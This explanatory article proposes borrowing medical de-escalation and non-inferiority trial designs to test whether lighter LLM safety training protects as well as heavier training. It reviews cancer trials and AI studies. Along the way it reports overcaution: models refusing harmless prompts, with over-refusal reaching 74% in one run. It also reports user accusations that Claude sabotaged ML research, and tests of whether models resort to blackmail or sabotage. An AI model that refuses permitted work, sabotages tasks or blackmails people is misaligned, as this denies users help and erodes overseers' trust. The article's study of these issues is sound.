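# Testing whether heavier safety training is needed using de-escalation trial designs

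## Safety training, its side effects and the idea of a de-escalation trial

Safety training teaches a language model to refuse, limit or redirect harmful requests. It follows pretraining, the long first phase in which the model learns to predict text. As side effects, heavy safety training may make a model refuse harmless requests or reason less well. A developer who suspects that lighter training would protect just as well could run a de-escalation trial, a design from medicine that tests whether less treatment than the current standard is good enough. In AI, such a trial would compare a model given the established safety training (the heavier arm) with a version given less of it (the lighter arm).

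### How safety training works

Most developers begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, a scoring system grades them, and training shifts the model towards answers that score well.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI makes the example answers for safety training. OpenAI attaches its written policy on a type of request, such as illicit wrongdoing or privacy, to a prompt and instructs a reasoning model to consult the policy before it replies. A judge model, which is a language model that scores other models' answers, then discards the unsafe replies. The training examples pair the remaining replies with the original prompt, without the policy text, so the new model learns to apply the policy without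 being shown it.

In the reinforcement learning stage each answer gets two scores between 0 and 1, one for safety ($s$) and one for helpfulness ($h$), and the reward is their product:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

In an invented example, a detailed and dangerous answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A bare "I can't help with that" is perfectly safe but nearly useless, and its reward is 0.1. A refusal that gives a reason and suggests a safe alternative gets 0.5. OpenAI's older method, refusal training, rewarded the model according to whether it had correctly refused, which did little to encourage useful answers within the safety limits.

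### Why a developer might want less of it

A high safety score is easy to get if the model doesn't also have to be useful. OpenAI acknowledges in *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, its short public account of the same work, that "a model can be safe if it refuses everything". Refusing a harmless request is called over-refusal, and safety training can increase it sharply. In an extreme case from *Safety for Whom?* (2026), one training run on a small open model cut unsafe responses from 26% to 0.1% but raised over-refusal from 2% to 74%.

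The other main side effect is the safety tax, a loss of general ability. *SAVeR²* (2026), a paper on reasoning models, defines it as the drop in a model's reasoning score after safety training, or zero if the score doesn't drop.

Developers have commercial reasons to care about both. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) reported that in November 2026 some users accused Anthropic's Claude models of sabotaging their machine-learning research, and that the company attributed the problem to overcaution. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, had already stated that unhelpfulness is "never trivially 'safe'" and that the risks of too much caution are as real as the risks of harm.

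None of this proves that any particular model has had too much safety training. Heavier training may provide enough protection to justify its side effects, and the only way to find out is to compare it with lighter training.

### The medical model

Doctors face the same problem with treatments that are effective but have harmful side effects. *Neoadjuvant Advantage, Adjuvant Challenge* (2026), a cancer review, describes de-escalation as deliberately reducing the intensity, duration, frequency or extent of treatment for patients who probably wouldn't benefit meaningfully from the full amount.

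A trial called CAP-IT did this with amoxicillin, an ordinary antibiotic. It tested lower doses and shorter courses in children with pneumonia, and counted how many needed antibiotics again. The investigators decided in advance to accept the lighter treatment if they could rule out a rise of 8 percentage points. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026), an AI paper that uses the same kind of test, reports CAP-IT's main result as a difference of 0.1 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −3.8 to 3.9. A confidence interval is the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. Its upper end was below 8, so the lighter treatment met the investigators' criterion.

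CAP-IT was a non-inferiority trial, and most people's idea of a trial is a different thing, the superiority trial. A superiority trial aims to show that one option is better than another. Its null hypothesis, the default position that the data have to overturn, is usually that the two options work equally well, as *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* explains. A non-inferiority trial aims to show that a new option is not worse than the standard by more than a set amount. That amount is the margin, written Δ. For safety training it is the largest loss of protection that will still count as acceptable. (It has nothing to do with the "safety margin" of a classifier, which is the band of harmless requests that the classifier blocks out of caution.)

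Researchers have to fix the margin before they see any results, because afterwards it is too easy to choose one that the results satisfy. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, adds that a margin tied to something real, such as a service agreement or a known level of measurement noise, is easier to defend than a round number.

### The hypotheses in symbols

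Protection needs a number too. The usual choice is the harmful compliance rate, the share of harmful test requests to which a model gives harmful help. AI papers often call it the attack success rate. Write $p_H$ for the true rate in the heavier arm and $p_L$ for the true rate in the lighter arm. A higher rate means worse protection, so $p_L - p_H$ is the protection lost by going lighter. The trial then sets two hypotheses against each other:

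$$H_0: p_L - p_H \ge \Delta \qquad \text{against} \qquad H_1: p_L - p_H < \Delta$$

The null hypothesis $H_0$ is that the lighter arm is unacceptably worse. The developer rejects it only when the upper confidence limit for the difference is below Δ. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom and Li, 2026) uses the same rule to compare AI decision systems, with a two-sided 95% interval. With that interval, a lighter arm whose true loss of protection is Δ or more passes by chance in at most about 2.5% of trials, compared with 5% for the 90% interval used in CAP-IT.

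This arrangement puts the burden of proof on the lighter version. If the developer runs too few prompts, the interval is so wide that its upper end exceeds the margin, and the developer keeps the heavier training.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

An ordinary superiority test that finds no significant difference does not show that two versions of a model are equally safe. Suppose a team tries 20 harmful prompts on each version. The one with heavier safety training gives harmful help once (5%) and the one with lighter training four times (20%). Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, gives a p-value of 0.34, far above the usual threshold of 0.05, even though the lighter version gave harmful help four times as often. A simple 95% interval for the difference (lighter minus heavier) runs from −5 to 35 percentage points, so the data are compatible with no loss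 of safety and also with a large one.

With 200 prompts per model and the same percentages, the counts are 10 and 40, and the p-value falls far below 0.001 even though only the size of the test has changed. Three prompts per model can never produce a significant result, because the p-value would be 0.10 even if one model refused all three and the other complied with all three.

Medical statisticians have warned for years that a non-significant result doesn't show that two groups are alike. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* observes that recruiting fewer participants makes such a result more likely without making the groups any more similar. Brom and Li apply the same reasoning to AI. When an interval contains zero and meets no other criterion, they report "no difference detected" and do not treat this as evidence that the two systems match.

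Some safety studies use very small tests. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), which describes a small Brazilian Portuguese model, compared successive mixes of safety-training data on 16 safety prompts, so a single answer moves the score by about 6 points. The final check used 218 prompts. Small samples can also show a difference that isn't real. In *Phantom Gains* (2026), a study of models that train on their own output, the refusal rate fell by 10 points on a 10-prompt test, but the fall disappeared with 50 prompts.

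The table compares the two ways of reading a result, using a margin of 2 percentage points. All the intervals are invented, and the first row is the 20-prompt test.

| 95% interval for $p_L - p_H$ (points) | Superiority test | Non-inferiority test |
|---|---|---|
| −5 to 35 | No significant difference | Not shown: a large loss is still possible |
| −0.6 to 1.6 | No significant difference | Lighter arm is non-inferior |
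| 0.3 to 1.7 | Heavier arm protects better | Lighter arm is non-inferior |
| 2.5 to 6.0 | Heavier arm protects better | Not shown: the loss exceeds the margin |

In the 0.3-to-1.7 row, the heavier training does protect better, but by less than the developer said would matter. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found a similar result in practice when it measured how safety scores change when a model runs inside a scaffold, the software that lets it work through a task in steps. One scaffold had a statistically significant effect that was still within the study's margin of 2 points.

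### Protection and cost: the two halves of success

A de-escalation trial has to show both that the lighter version's protection is non-inferior and that it has fewer drawbacks. Without the second result, the developer has accepted a possible loss of protection, up to the margin, for no benefit. The same reasoning applies in medicine. *Assessing the Justification, Funding, Success, and Survival Outcomes of Randomized Noninferiority Trials* notes that patients may reasonably accept a slight loss of effect if the new option is cheaper, easier to take or has fewer adverse effects, as in a breast cancer trial where the shorter drug course also caused fewer severe ones.

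The side-effect half is an ordinary superiority test. Let $c_H$ and $c_L$ be the size of the side effect in the heavier and lighter arms, measured for example by the over-refusal rate. The null hypothesis is that the lighter arm does not reduce the side effect, $c_L - c_H \ge 0$, and the developer rejects it when the upper confidence limit of the difference is below zero. Brom and Li require a method to pass both halves before they call the result an "efficiency gain". They also distinguish a clean gain from a trade-off, in which the method uses less of one resource but more of another. That distinction would matter if the model in the lighter arm refused fewer harmless requests but reasoned worse.

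With invented figures again, a trial might use 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts per arm. The harmful compliance rate is 3.0% in the heavier arm and 3.5% in the lighter one. The interval for the difference runs from −0.6 to 1.6 points, which is below the margin of 2, so the trial meets the protection criterion. Over-refusal is 12% in the heavier arm and 7% in the lighter one, and the interval for that change runs from −6.8 to −3.2 points. Because the whole interval is below zero, the trial also meets the over-refusal criterion and succeeds. If over-refusal had fallen only to 11.5%, the interval would have run from −2.5 to 1.5 points. The trial would then have failed despite meeting the protection criterion, because the developer could not show that the lighter training left anyone better off.

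### Has any developer run one?

As of early December 2026, no AI developer appears to have published a pre-registered de-escalation trial of safety training, meaning one where the developer put the outcome, the margin and the analysis on record before collecting the data. A comparison of this kind that has gone unnoticed may still exist in a system card, the long technical document that companies release alongside a model.

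The closest existing work to a de-escalation trial is probably the controlled experiment by Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI. They trained two models with the same architecture, pretraining data and amount of safety training. One received refusal training and the other a newer method that rewards helpfulness within safety limits. They scored four answers per prompt from each model, using about 9,000 prompts drawn from real ChatGPT use. Human reviewers separately checked a smaller set and rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the new model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%.

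In medical terms, this was a change of drug at the same dose, so it cannot show whether a lower dose would be enough. The paper also describes safety on openly malicious requests as "comparable" but sets no margin in its main analysis. It mentions a small regression on malicious requests for help with illicit acts and suggests that the extra failures were probably less severe, which may well be right. But without a margin fixed beforehand, readers cannot check whether the regression was small enough to count as "comparable".

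Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* comes closer to testing a lower dose. It reports that 3 million tokens (word fragments) of training examples about ethical dilemmas brought the same improvement as a dataset 28 times larger. The examples differed in content as well as amount, so the saving does not come from the smaller dose alone. The tests also measured whether a model would resort to actions like blackmail or sabotaging research, rather than whether it would answer harmful requests. The comparison again had no non-inferiority margin.

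*Safety Under Scaffolding* did set a margin of 2 points, chosen as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy a model. It tested for equivalence, which is a stricter standard than non-inferiority because it rules out a large difference in either direction. Only 4 of the 12 comparisons on individual benchmarks met that standard. However, the study varied the software around the models and did not change their safety training.

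## What cancer trials of lighter treatment found

Cancer doctors have run de-escalation trials since the early 1970s. Several lighter treatments worked about as well as the heavier ones they replaced, but others did not. In one case, patients on a supposedly gentler drug died sooner and had as many severe side effects.

### Smaller operations for breast cancer

For much of the twentieth century, the usual operation for breast cancer was the radical mastectomy, which the American surgeon William Halsted pioneered. Breast Cancer Trials' *Breast Cancer Treatment De-Escalation* describes how the surgeon removed the whole breast, the skin, the muscle underneath and the lymph glands. Halsted believed that cancer spread outwards from the tumour, so a wider operation should remove more of it. According to *Progress in Local Treatment of Breast Cancer*, nobody seriously challenged this theory for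 several decades. Bernard Fisher, the surgeon who tested it, suspected that breast cancer was a disease of the whole body, in which case removing more tissue around the tumour would do little to improve survival.

Fisher's trial, NSABP B-04, began in 1971 and was named after the American research group that ran it. It included 1,079 women whose lymph nodes showed no sign of cancer on examination. One group had a radical mastectomy. The second had only the breast removed, followed by radiotherapy. The third also had only the breast removed, and surgeons removed the lymph nodes later if cancer appeared in them. A further 586 women, whose nodes seemed to contain cancer, had either a radical mastectomy or breast removal with radiotherapy.

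*Twenty-five-year follow-up of a randomized trial comparing radical mastectomy, total mastectomy* (2002) reports the trial's final results. The investigators compared the groups using a hazard ratio, the death rate in one group divided by the death rate in another, so 1 means no difference. The hazard ratio for women who had only the breast removed, compared with those who had the radical operation, was 1.03 (95% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.23). The other two comparisons gave 1.08 and 1.06. The investigators concluded that radical mastectomy had no advantage, but acknowledged that a difference of a few percentage points was still possible.

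Findings from the lymph nodes help to explain the result. About 40% of the women who had the radical operation had cancer in the nodes that the surgeons removed. Because the women were assigned to groups at random, a similar share of those who kept their nodes probably had cancer there too, but it became visible in fewer than half of those cases. If a woman given the lighter treatment later needed an operation on her nodes, surgeons could still perform it.

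Fisher's group went further in 1976 with NSABP B-06, which compared mastectomy (removal of the whole breast), lumpectomy (removal of the tumour and a little tissue around it), and lumpectomy with radiotherapy. *Twenty-year follow-up of a randomized trial comparing total mastectomy, lumpectomy* (2002) covers 1,851 women and reports no significant difference in survival among the three groups. Compared with mastectomy, the hazard ratio for death was 1.05 after lumpectomy alone and 0.97 after lumpectomy with radiotherapy.

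After 20 years, however, the cancer had come back in the same breast in 39.2% of the women who had lumpectomy alone and in 14.3% of those who also had radiotherapy. Judged by survival alone, the two lighter treatments would have looked equally good. Because radiotherapy made recurrence less common, doctors adopted lumpectomy with radiotherapy. Radiotherapy has risks of its own. In B-06 it seemed to reduce deaths from breast cancer slightly, but a rise in deaths from other causes partly offset this gain.

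The length of the trial mattered too. *De-Escalating the Management of In Situ and Invasive Breast Cancer* reports five-year recurrence rates of 27.9% without radiotherapy and 7.7% with it. Nearly half of the recurrences in the radiotherapy group therefore came after the fifth year.

A trial in Milan had a similar result. Between 1973 and 1980, investigators randomly assigned 701 women with tumours no larger than 2 cm to radical mastectomy or to removal of about a quarter of the breast followed by radiotherapy. *Twenty-year follow-up of a randomized study comparing breast-conserving surgery* (2002) reports that the cancer came back locally in 30 women after the smaller operation and in 8 after the radical one. But after a median of 20 years, the death rates were almost identical, at 41.7% and 41.2%.

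None of these trials had a non-inferiority margin, and by today's standards each was too small to settle the question alone. In the Milan trial, a rough 95% interval for the difference in deaths runs from −7 to 8 percentage points, which includes a loss that most patients would care about. The case for smaller operations is strong because separate trials in different countries followed women for two decades or more and kept finding nearly equal survival.

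### The transplant years

While surgeons were reducing treatment, some chemotherapy specialists were increasing it. Chemotherapy damages the bone marrow, which makes blood cells, and this damage limits the dose a patient can take. In the late 1970s, doctors began to get around this limit in breast cancer by removing some of a woman's marrow or blood stem cells, giving her high-dose chemotherapy and then returning the cells. GAO's *Health Insurance* (1996), a report by the US Congress's audit office, puts the dose at 2 to 10 times the standard one.

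The early evidence for the idea was much weaker than the theory. It came mostly from small studies with no comparison group, and from a 1993 study that compared transplant patients with women treated in the past. GAO pointed out that the transplant patients may have had a better outlook to begin with. Still, the theory was easy to believe. Jame Abraham, an oncologist who trained at the US National Cancer Institute in those years, recalls in *Forgotten Lessons From South Africa* how he drew dose-response curves for women with advanced cancer to explain why a higher dose should work better.

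Use of the transplant spread anyway, from an estimated 522 patients in 1989 to about 4,000 in 1994. It was a procedure, not a new drug, so it did not need approval from the US Food and Drug Administration. Many insurers refused to pay at first, which could have slowed the spread, but patients sued. A California jury awarded $89 million to a man whose insurer had refused to pay for his late wife's transplant. GAO interviewed 12 insurers in 1995 and found that all covered the treatment, although seven called it experimental. Nine mentioned the threat of lawsuits as a reason for covering it.

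The transplant became very hard to test once it was widely available. A randomised trial would assign some women to ordinary chemotherapy, and many would not take that chance when they could get the transplant elsewhere. Howard, Kenline and colleagues (2010), in *Is comparative effectiveness research effective?*, estimate that fewer than 10% of the women who had transplants in the 1990s were in a randomised trial. For two of the trials, researchers expected to enrol about 1,000 women in three years, but it took seven, according to Testing Treatments' *bone marrow transplantation*.

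In 1995 the South African oncologist Werner Bezwoda reported a randomised trial in which women with advanced breast cancer lived longer after high-dose treatment. In May 1999 he presented a second positive trial at the main American cancer conference. At the same meeting, investigators from the United States and Sweden presented three trials that showed no overall survival advantage. According to California Healthline's *Breast Cancer*, only one of five studies showed a clear improvement in survival.

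Auditors then went to Johannesburg and searched more than 15,000 sets of medical records for the 90 patients in the 1995 trial (Weiss, Gill and Hudis, 2001, *An On-Site Audit of the South African Trial of High-Dose Chemotherapy*). They found records for 61. Only 25 seemed to have received their assigned treatment at about the right time, and 22 of those had the high dose, so there was almost no comparison group. For the second trial, the auditors saw records for only 58 of the 154 reported patients, and all 58 appeared to have had the high dose (Weiss, Hudis and Beveridge, 2001, *On-site audits of the two clinical trials reported from South Africa*). Neither trial showed any sign of proper randomisation.

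The fraud in the South African trials made the treatment more respectable. An evaluation programme run by the Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers had reached unfavourable conclusions in 1988, 1990 and 1994, but its 1996 assessment was favourable. Howard and colleagues also credit falling death rates from the procedure itself for its growing acceptance. *Research Misconduct in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* calls the trials "crucial in promoting the treatment", which is probably too strong for the start of the boom, because use had already risen nearly eightfold before the 1995 paper came out.

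Estimates of how many women had the treatment differ. *The controversy over high-dose chemotherapy with autologous bone marrow transplant* (Mello and Brennan, 2001) puts the number at more than 41,000 in the 1990s. *When Clinical Trials Are Compromised*, by a patient advocate, puts it at more than 20,000 American women by the end of the decade.

*High-dose chemotherapy with autologous stem-cell support as adjuvant therapy in breast cancer* (2011) is the best summary of what patients gained from high-dose treatment. It pools 15 randomised trials with 6,210 patients whose cancer had not yet spread to distant organs. High-dose treatment delayed relapse, with a hazard ratio of 0.87. The hazard ratio for death was 0.94, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.02, so a small survival benefit is still possible. That benefit would have to justify a very toxic treatment that cost between $80,000 and more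 than $150,000 in the mid-1990s, compared with roughly $15,000 to $40,000 for ordinary chemotherapy.

The transplant trials tested whether more treatment was better, so they were not de-escalation trials. They are relevant because they show how a heavier treatment can become normal practice before anyone has properly compared it with a lighter one, after which even agreeing to the comparison feels like a sacrifice.

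### TAILORx and the choice of patients

In later trials, researchers chose more carefully which patients should get less treatment. TAILORx, probably the best-known success, tested whether women with a common type of early breast cancer could skip chemotherapy and take hormone-blocking drugs alone. Their tumours grew in response to hormones, did not have high levels of a growth-promoting protein called HER2, and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

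The investigators used Oncotype DX, a test that measures the activity of 21 genes in a tumour sample and gives a recurrence score from 0 to 100. Women who scored 10 or less had hormone therapy alone, and those who scored 26 or more had chemotherapy as well. Only women with scores from 11 to 25 entered the randomised comparison, because doctors didn't know which treatment was right for them.

More than 10,000 women joined the study, and 6,711 of them were in the middle group. Sparano and colleagues reported in 2018 that after nine years, 83.3% of the women on hormone therapy alone were alive without a recurrence or a new cancer, compared with 84.3% of those who also had chemotherapy. Overall survival was 93.9% with hormone therapy alone and 93.8% with both treatments. The hazard ratio for recurrence, new cancer or death was 1.08, with a confidence interval from 0.94 to 1.24. The investigators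 had planned the trial to rule out a ratio of 1.32.

The result did not apply equally to everyone, as women aged 50 or under with scores from 16 to 25 seemed to get some benefit from chemotherapy. Treatment can also be too light. *De-Escalating Anticancer Treatment* (Ferrero, Bouriga and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of women with scores of 31 or more in which a stronger chemotherapy combination improved five-year survival. The score therefore helps identify both people who can safely have less treatment and people who should not.

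Results in colon cancer were more mixed. The standard treatment after surgery for cancer that had reached the lymph nodes was six months of chemotherapy. According to Ferrero and colleagues, three months may be as effective for lower-risk patients, but the case was stronger for the drug combination CAPOX than for FOLFOX. Patients with more advanced tumours were more likely to benefit from the full six months.

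### Cetuximab, the gentler drug that wasn't

Throat cancers linked to the human papillomavirus (HPV) seemed ideal candidates for lighter treatment. They respond well to radiotherapy combined with cisplatin, a chemotherapy drug, and many patients live for decades afterwards with any damage cisplatin has done to their hearing and kidneys.

Cetuximab seemed a sensible replacement for cisplatin. It is an antibody that blocks a growth signal on cancer cells, and its typical side effect is a skin rash. In 2006 Bonner and colleagues had shown that patients with head and neck cancer lived longer with radiotherapy plus cetuximab than with radiotherapy alone. But no large trial had yet compared cetuximab with cisplatin in HPV-positive patients, so it was unclear whether cetuximab worked as well.

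Two trials did so, with results published in *The Lancet* in 2019. De-ESCALaTE HPV, which Mehanna and colleagues ran in the United Kingdom, Ireland and the Netherlands, enrolled 334 low-risk patients, all non-smokers or fairly light smokers. Its main outcome was the number of severe side effects. RTOG 1016, a non-inferiority trial that Gillison and colleagues ran in North America, randomised 849 patients. Its main outcome was overall survival.

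| Trial and outcome | Cisplatin | Cetuximab |
|---|---|---|
| De-ESCALaTE HPV: alive at 2 years | 97.5% | 89.4% |
| De-ESCALaTE HPV: recurrence within 2 years | 6.0% | 16.1% |
| De-ESCALaTE HPV: severe side effects per patient | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| RTOG 1016: alive at 5 years | 84.6% | 77.9% |
| RTOG 1016: cancer back in the throat or neck within 5 years | 9.9% | 17.3% |
| RTOG 1016: moderate to severe early side effects | 81.7% | 77.4% |
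| RTOG 1016: moderate to severe late side effects | 20.4% | 16.5% |

In RTOG 1016, the margin was a hazard ratio for death of 1.45. The estimate was also 1.45, with an upper confidence limit of 1.94, so cetuximab clearly failed the test. The differences in side effects could have been due to chance.

De-ESCALaTE HPV is the more striking of the two trials because its main outcome, severe side effects, was what cetuximab was supposed to improve. Patients on cetuximab had different side effects but no fewer severe ones. The investigators also counted deaths and recurrences, and patients on cetuximab died at about five times the rate of the other group. The number of deaths was small, so that ratio is imprecise (the interval runs from 1.7 to 14.7), but even the lower end is a serious loss. If the investigators had measured only side effects, they could have left doctors to choose either drug.

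Cetuximab therefore failed to meet both requirements of a de-escalation trial. It protected patients less well, and neither trial showed that it was easier on them overall. Nobody could have predicted this from the drug's reputation or its earlier success against radiotherapy alone.

There is weaker evidence that cutting the dose of a working drug can also do harm. Ferrero and colleagues describe a review of chemotherapy for solid tumours in which patients who received less than about 80% to 85% of the planned dose, depending on the drugs, did not live as long. However, doctors often cut the dose because a patient is already doing badly, so poor health may explain some of the difference.

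### The wider record

In *Mapping the current landscape of locoregional therapy de-escalation trials*, McCrorie, Stobart and colleagues (2025) found 97 recent and ongoing studies of less surgery or less radiotherapy in early breast cancer, with up to 94,866 planned participants. About half were randomised. Of the 43 randomised trials that gave details of their design, 38 were non-inferiority trials. The review describes how people run these studies and does not count how many of the lighter treatments succeeded.

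Its main finding is that the research is slow and repetitive. The median study lasts nine years, partly because most of these patients do well. When few women have a recurrence under either treatment, investigators must follow thousands of patients for years to rule out a small difference. Only 27 of the 44 studies with recruitment figures reached their target. Most of the studies that reported their statistical power accepted 80%, so one trial in five would fail even if the lighter treatment were as good as the investigators assumed.

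Different groups kept asking nearly the same question. McCrorie and colleagues found 13 studies of external radiotherapy to only part of the breast, which together planned to recruit 16,249 women. The studies set slightly different limits on age and tumour size, which makes their results harder to combine.

The review also found that few of its 97 studies used the benefits of lighter treatment as a main outcome. Five used side effects or complications, and three used patients' own reports as a main or joint main outcome. Most focused on recurrence or survival. Only six included an explicit statement that patient advocates had helped to design them.

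### Why good results spread slowly

Doctors may not change what they do after a successful trial. The American Z0011 trial found that many women with cancer in one or two sentinel nodes, the first lymph nodes a tumour would normally reach, did not need the rest removed. European doctors did not accept the result. According to McCrorie and colleagues, they objected to the choice of patients, the number of events and poor checks on how the radiotherapy had been given. Researchers then set up five large European trials, with 11,930 patients in total, to retest the finding. Three missed their recruitment targets.

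According to the review, this delay was harmful, and earlier consultation might have prevented it. But the doubters had some reason for doubt, because Z0011 had closed early with 891 of a planned 1,900 patients. People who are already comfortable with the heavier treatment need convincing evidence to change, and any weakness in a de-escalation trial gives them a reason to wait.

Researchers may also demand more evidence for giving less treatment than for adding a new one. Abraham reports that Beth Emery, a patient advocate, asked researchers at a breast cancer conference whether they were doing this. Surgeons had removed 32 of her lymph nodes even though her cancer had already responded completely to drugs. Non-inferiority trials put the burden of proof on the lighter treatment for good reason. But there is a double standard, because thousands of women had bone marrow transplants without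 comparable proof.

Financial incentives also favor heavier treatment. Drug companies earn more when doctors use more of a drug, and Abraham says that de-escalation studies are harder to fund, publish and adopt. Some patients are also wary of lighter treatment. The surgeon Bruce Mann told Breast Cancer Trials that when he mentions breast-conserving surgery, many patients and couples immediately ask him to take the whole breast off. Most are happy to avoid a treatment once they understand that it is safe.

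Doctors can be slow to give up a treatment even when a trial has linked it to harm. Howard and colleagues cite the blood pressure drug doxazosin, which American doctors were still prescribing at 78% of the peak rate three years after a large trial linked it to more heart problems. Bone marrow transplants for breast cancer were an exception, and a year after the 1999 conference their use had fallen to less than 20% of its peak. Howard and colleagues suggest that the severe side effects made patients and their referring doctors see the transplant as worse than ordinary chemotherapy, not just equal to it. Hospitals mostly followed the patients and referring doctors, and those that had enrolled patients in the trials were, if anything, slower than the rest to stop.

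### Three differences between patients and models

A developer can test the heavier and lighter versions of a model on the same prompts as many times as it likes, whereas a patient who has had one treatment cannot go back and try the other. The developer can also test a version with no safety training if the model stays in the laboratory, while doctors usually cannot leave a treatable cancer untreated for comparison. But people who want harmful help will study a model's defences and deliberately change their approach, whereas a tumour that becomes resistant to a drug does not do so deliberately.

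## What lighter safety training consists of, and what experiments on its amount show

Unlike chemotherapy, safety training has no single dose to reduce, so a developer first has to decide what "lighter" means. The lighter arm should start from the same model as the heavier arm and go through the same process, with one part reduced.

### Ways to make safety training lighter

The table lists the main options. Each can also change something else, which would make a trial's result harder to interpret.

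| What the developer changes | Example | What else may change |
|---|---|---|
| Number of safety examples | 1,000 instead of 1,800 | The range of harms they cover |
| Share of safety data in the training mix | 17% instead of 50% | The amount of general training |
| Reinforcement learning on safety prompts | Half as many steps | The amount of practice at other tasks |
| Penalty for unsafe answers | A mild violation costs less | The line between safe and unsafe |
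| Target behaviour | A partial answer instead of a refusal | The length and tone of answers |

A developer can reduce the share of safety examples in a training set without reducing their number, and vice versa. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) describes an experiment that used 4,000 safety examples in every version and increased the general examples from 4,000 to 20,000, so the safety share fell from 50% to about 17%. With more general data, the models lost less of their general ability but also gained less safety.

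OpenAI's reward multiplies helpfulness by safety, so a developer could weaken the penalty by raising the safety scores of borderline answers. Suppose a borderline answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety. Its reward is 0.45, slightly less than the 0.5 for a refusal that suggests a safe alternative, so training favours the refusal. If the developer raises the safety score to 0.7, the reward becomes 0.63 and training favours the borderline answer. The model will learn to answer more borderline requests, even though the developer has removed no examples.

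Changing the target behaviour doesn't necessarily reduce the amount of training. A developer can replace flat refusals with partial answers and keep the same number of examples and steps. Users might well call the result lighter because the model turns them away less often, but the change doesn't test whether less training would be enough.

Most published experiments vary the number or share of safety examples. Much less is known about shorter reinforcement learning or a weaker penalty.

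### Why everything else has to stay the same

Suppose a developer removes half the safety examples and also switches to a newer base model. If the harmful compliance rate doesn't change, the newer model may have made up for the missing training. Few developers would make that mistake, but smaller changes are easy to overlook.

When a model trains on fewer examples with the same number of passes through them, it also gets fewer updates, which are the adjustments training makes after each batch of examples. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, trained a small model on sets of between 100 and 63,094 pairs of answers. At their batch size, the largest set works out to about 490 updates and the smallest to one or two. They acknowledge that the experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the amount of data.

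The developer could repeat the smaller set until the number of updates matches, but then the model would see each example more often. The developer can't hold both the number of updates and the repetitions per example constant, so it has to choose one and say which. If the aim is to decide whether to adopt a lighter process as a whole, it is reasonable to let the number of updates fall, because it would fall in practice too.

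The content of the examples should also stay the same, which usually means giving the lighter arm a random sample of the heavier arm's data. Even the grammar of the prompts can matter. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) rewrote harmful questions as instructions, so that a question about how to break into a house became a request for a guide to doing it. Models trained on the questions complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on the instructions.

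The harmless examples in the mix also matter. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), 248 harmless examples that resembled the harmful ones balanced safety and over-refusal better than about 22,000 general ones did.

### The first experiments on amount

*Llama 2* (2023) describes an early experiment that Meta ran while developing the Llama 2 family of open models. Meta trained six versions on 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of about 100,000 safety examples, along with the same set of roughly 900,000 examples of helpful behaviour. As the safety data increased, the average safety score rose and the worst answers gradually disappeared. Average helpfulness stayed the same, perhaps because the models already had so much helpfulness data.

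Over-refusal increased with more safety data, but even with all of it, the model wrongly refused only about 0.05% of ordinary prompts. It refused a much larger share of 210 harmless prompts that Meta had written to look dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet. A de-escalation trial that used only ordinary prompts would have found almost no over-refusal to reduce.

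Meta measured safety with the scoring models it had built for training. Training pushes a model towards answers that those scorers rate highly, so the scores may have risen faster than actual safety did.

Bianchi and colleagues studied much smaller amounts. They added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples, mostly refusals, to 20,000 general ones and trained three open models on the mix. Answers became less harmful with only 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 were enough for a large improvement. Scores on general benchmarks barely changed. But with 2,000 safety examples, the main model treated more than half of 50 harmless prompts (such as one asking where to shoot a photo) as dangerous.

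A developer would hope to find this pattern before a de-escalation trial. Most of the protection came from the first several hundred examples, and the model with the most examples refused too much. But 50 prompts is a small test. The harmful requests were also undisguised, and Bianchi and colleagues expected expert attackers to get round the training.

*MART* (2023) also varied the amount of safety data, by raising or lowering the quality score an example needed for inclusion. Safety and helpfulness stayed fairly stable. However, a stricter threshold left fewer but better examples, so quality may have made up for quantity.

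A few hundred examples are not always enough. Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Dialectics of Alignment*, fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 800 safe and informative answers, and the model's safety score stayed about the same. Bianchi and colleagues had used mostly refusals, which may be easier for a model to learn from a small set. A developer therefore can't assume that the number of examples that worked in one study will be enough with different data.

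### Curated data against more data

In *Equilibrate RLHF*, Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used much larger amounts of safety data. They mixed safety examples with about 260,000 general ones, training one model on 20,000 safety examples and another on 60,000. A third model had only 14,000, in proportions chosen after they studied how different types of harmful request respond to training. The table gives the results for Llama3-8B. WildChat is a collection of real chatbot conversations, and Bal-Safe is a set of 10,000 difficult requests from the researchers' own search app.

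| Result | 20,000 examples | 60,000 examples | 14,000 curated examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers on BeaverTails | 2.8% | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| Unsafe answers on WildChat | 9.7% | 4.8% | 6.5% |
| Unsafe answers on Bal-Safe | 29.1% | 22.4% | 9.8% |
| Average general ability (out of 100) | 67.3 | 59.8 | 67.9 |

The model trained on the curated set had better general ability than the 60,000-example model and was far safer on Bal-Safe, but it was less safe on the two public test sets. On WildChat, its protection was 1.7 percentage points lower (rough 95% interval 0.5 to 2.8), so it would have failed a non-inferiority test with a 2-point margin. Tan and colleagues also used a different training method for the curated model, so it's unclear how much of its performance came from the choice of examples.

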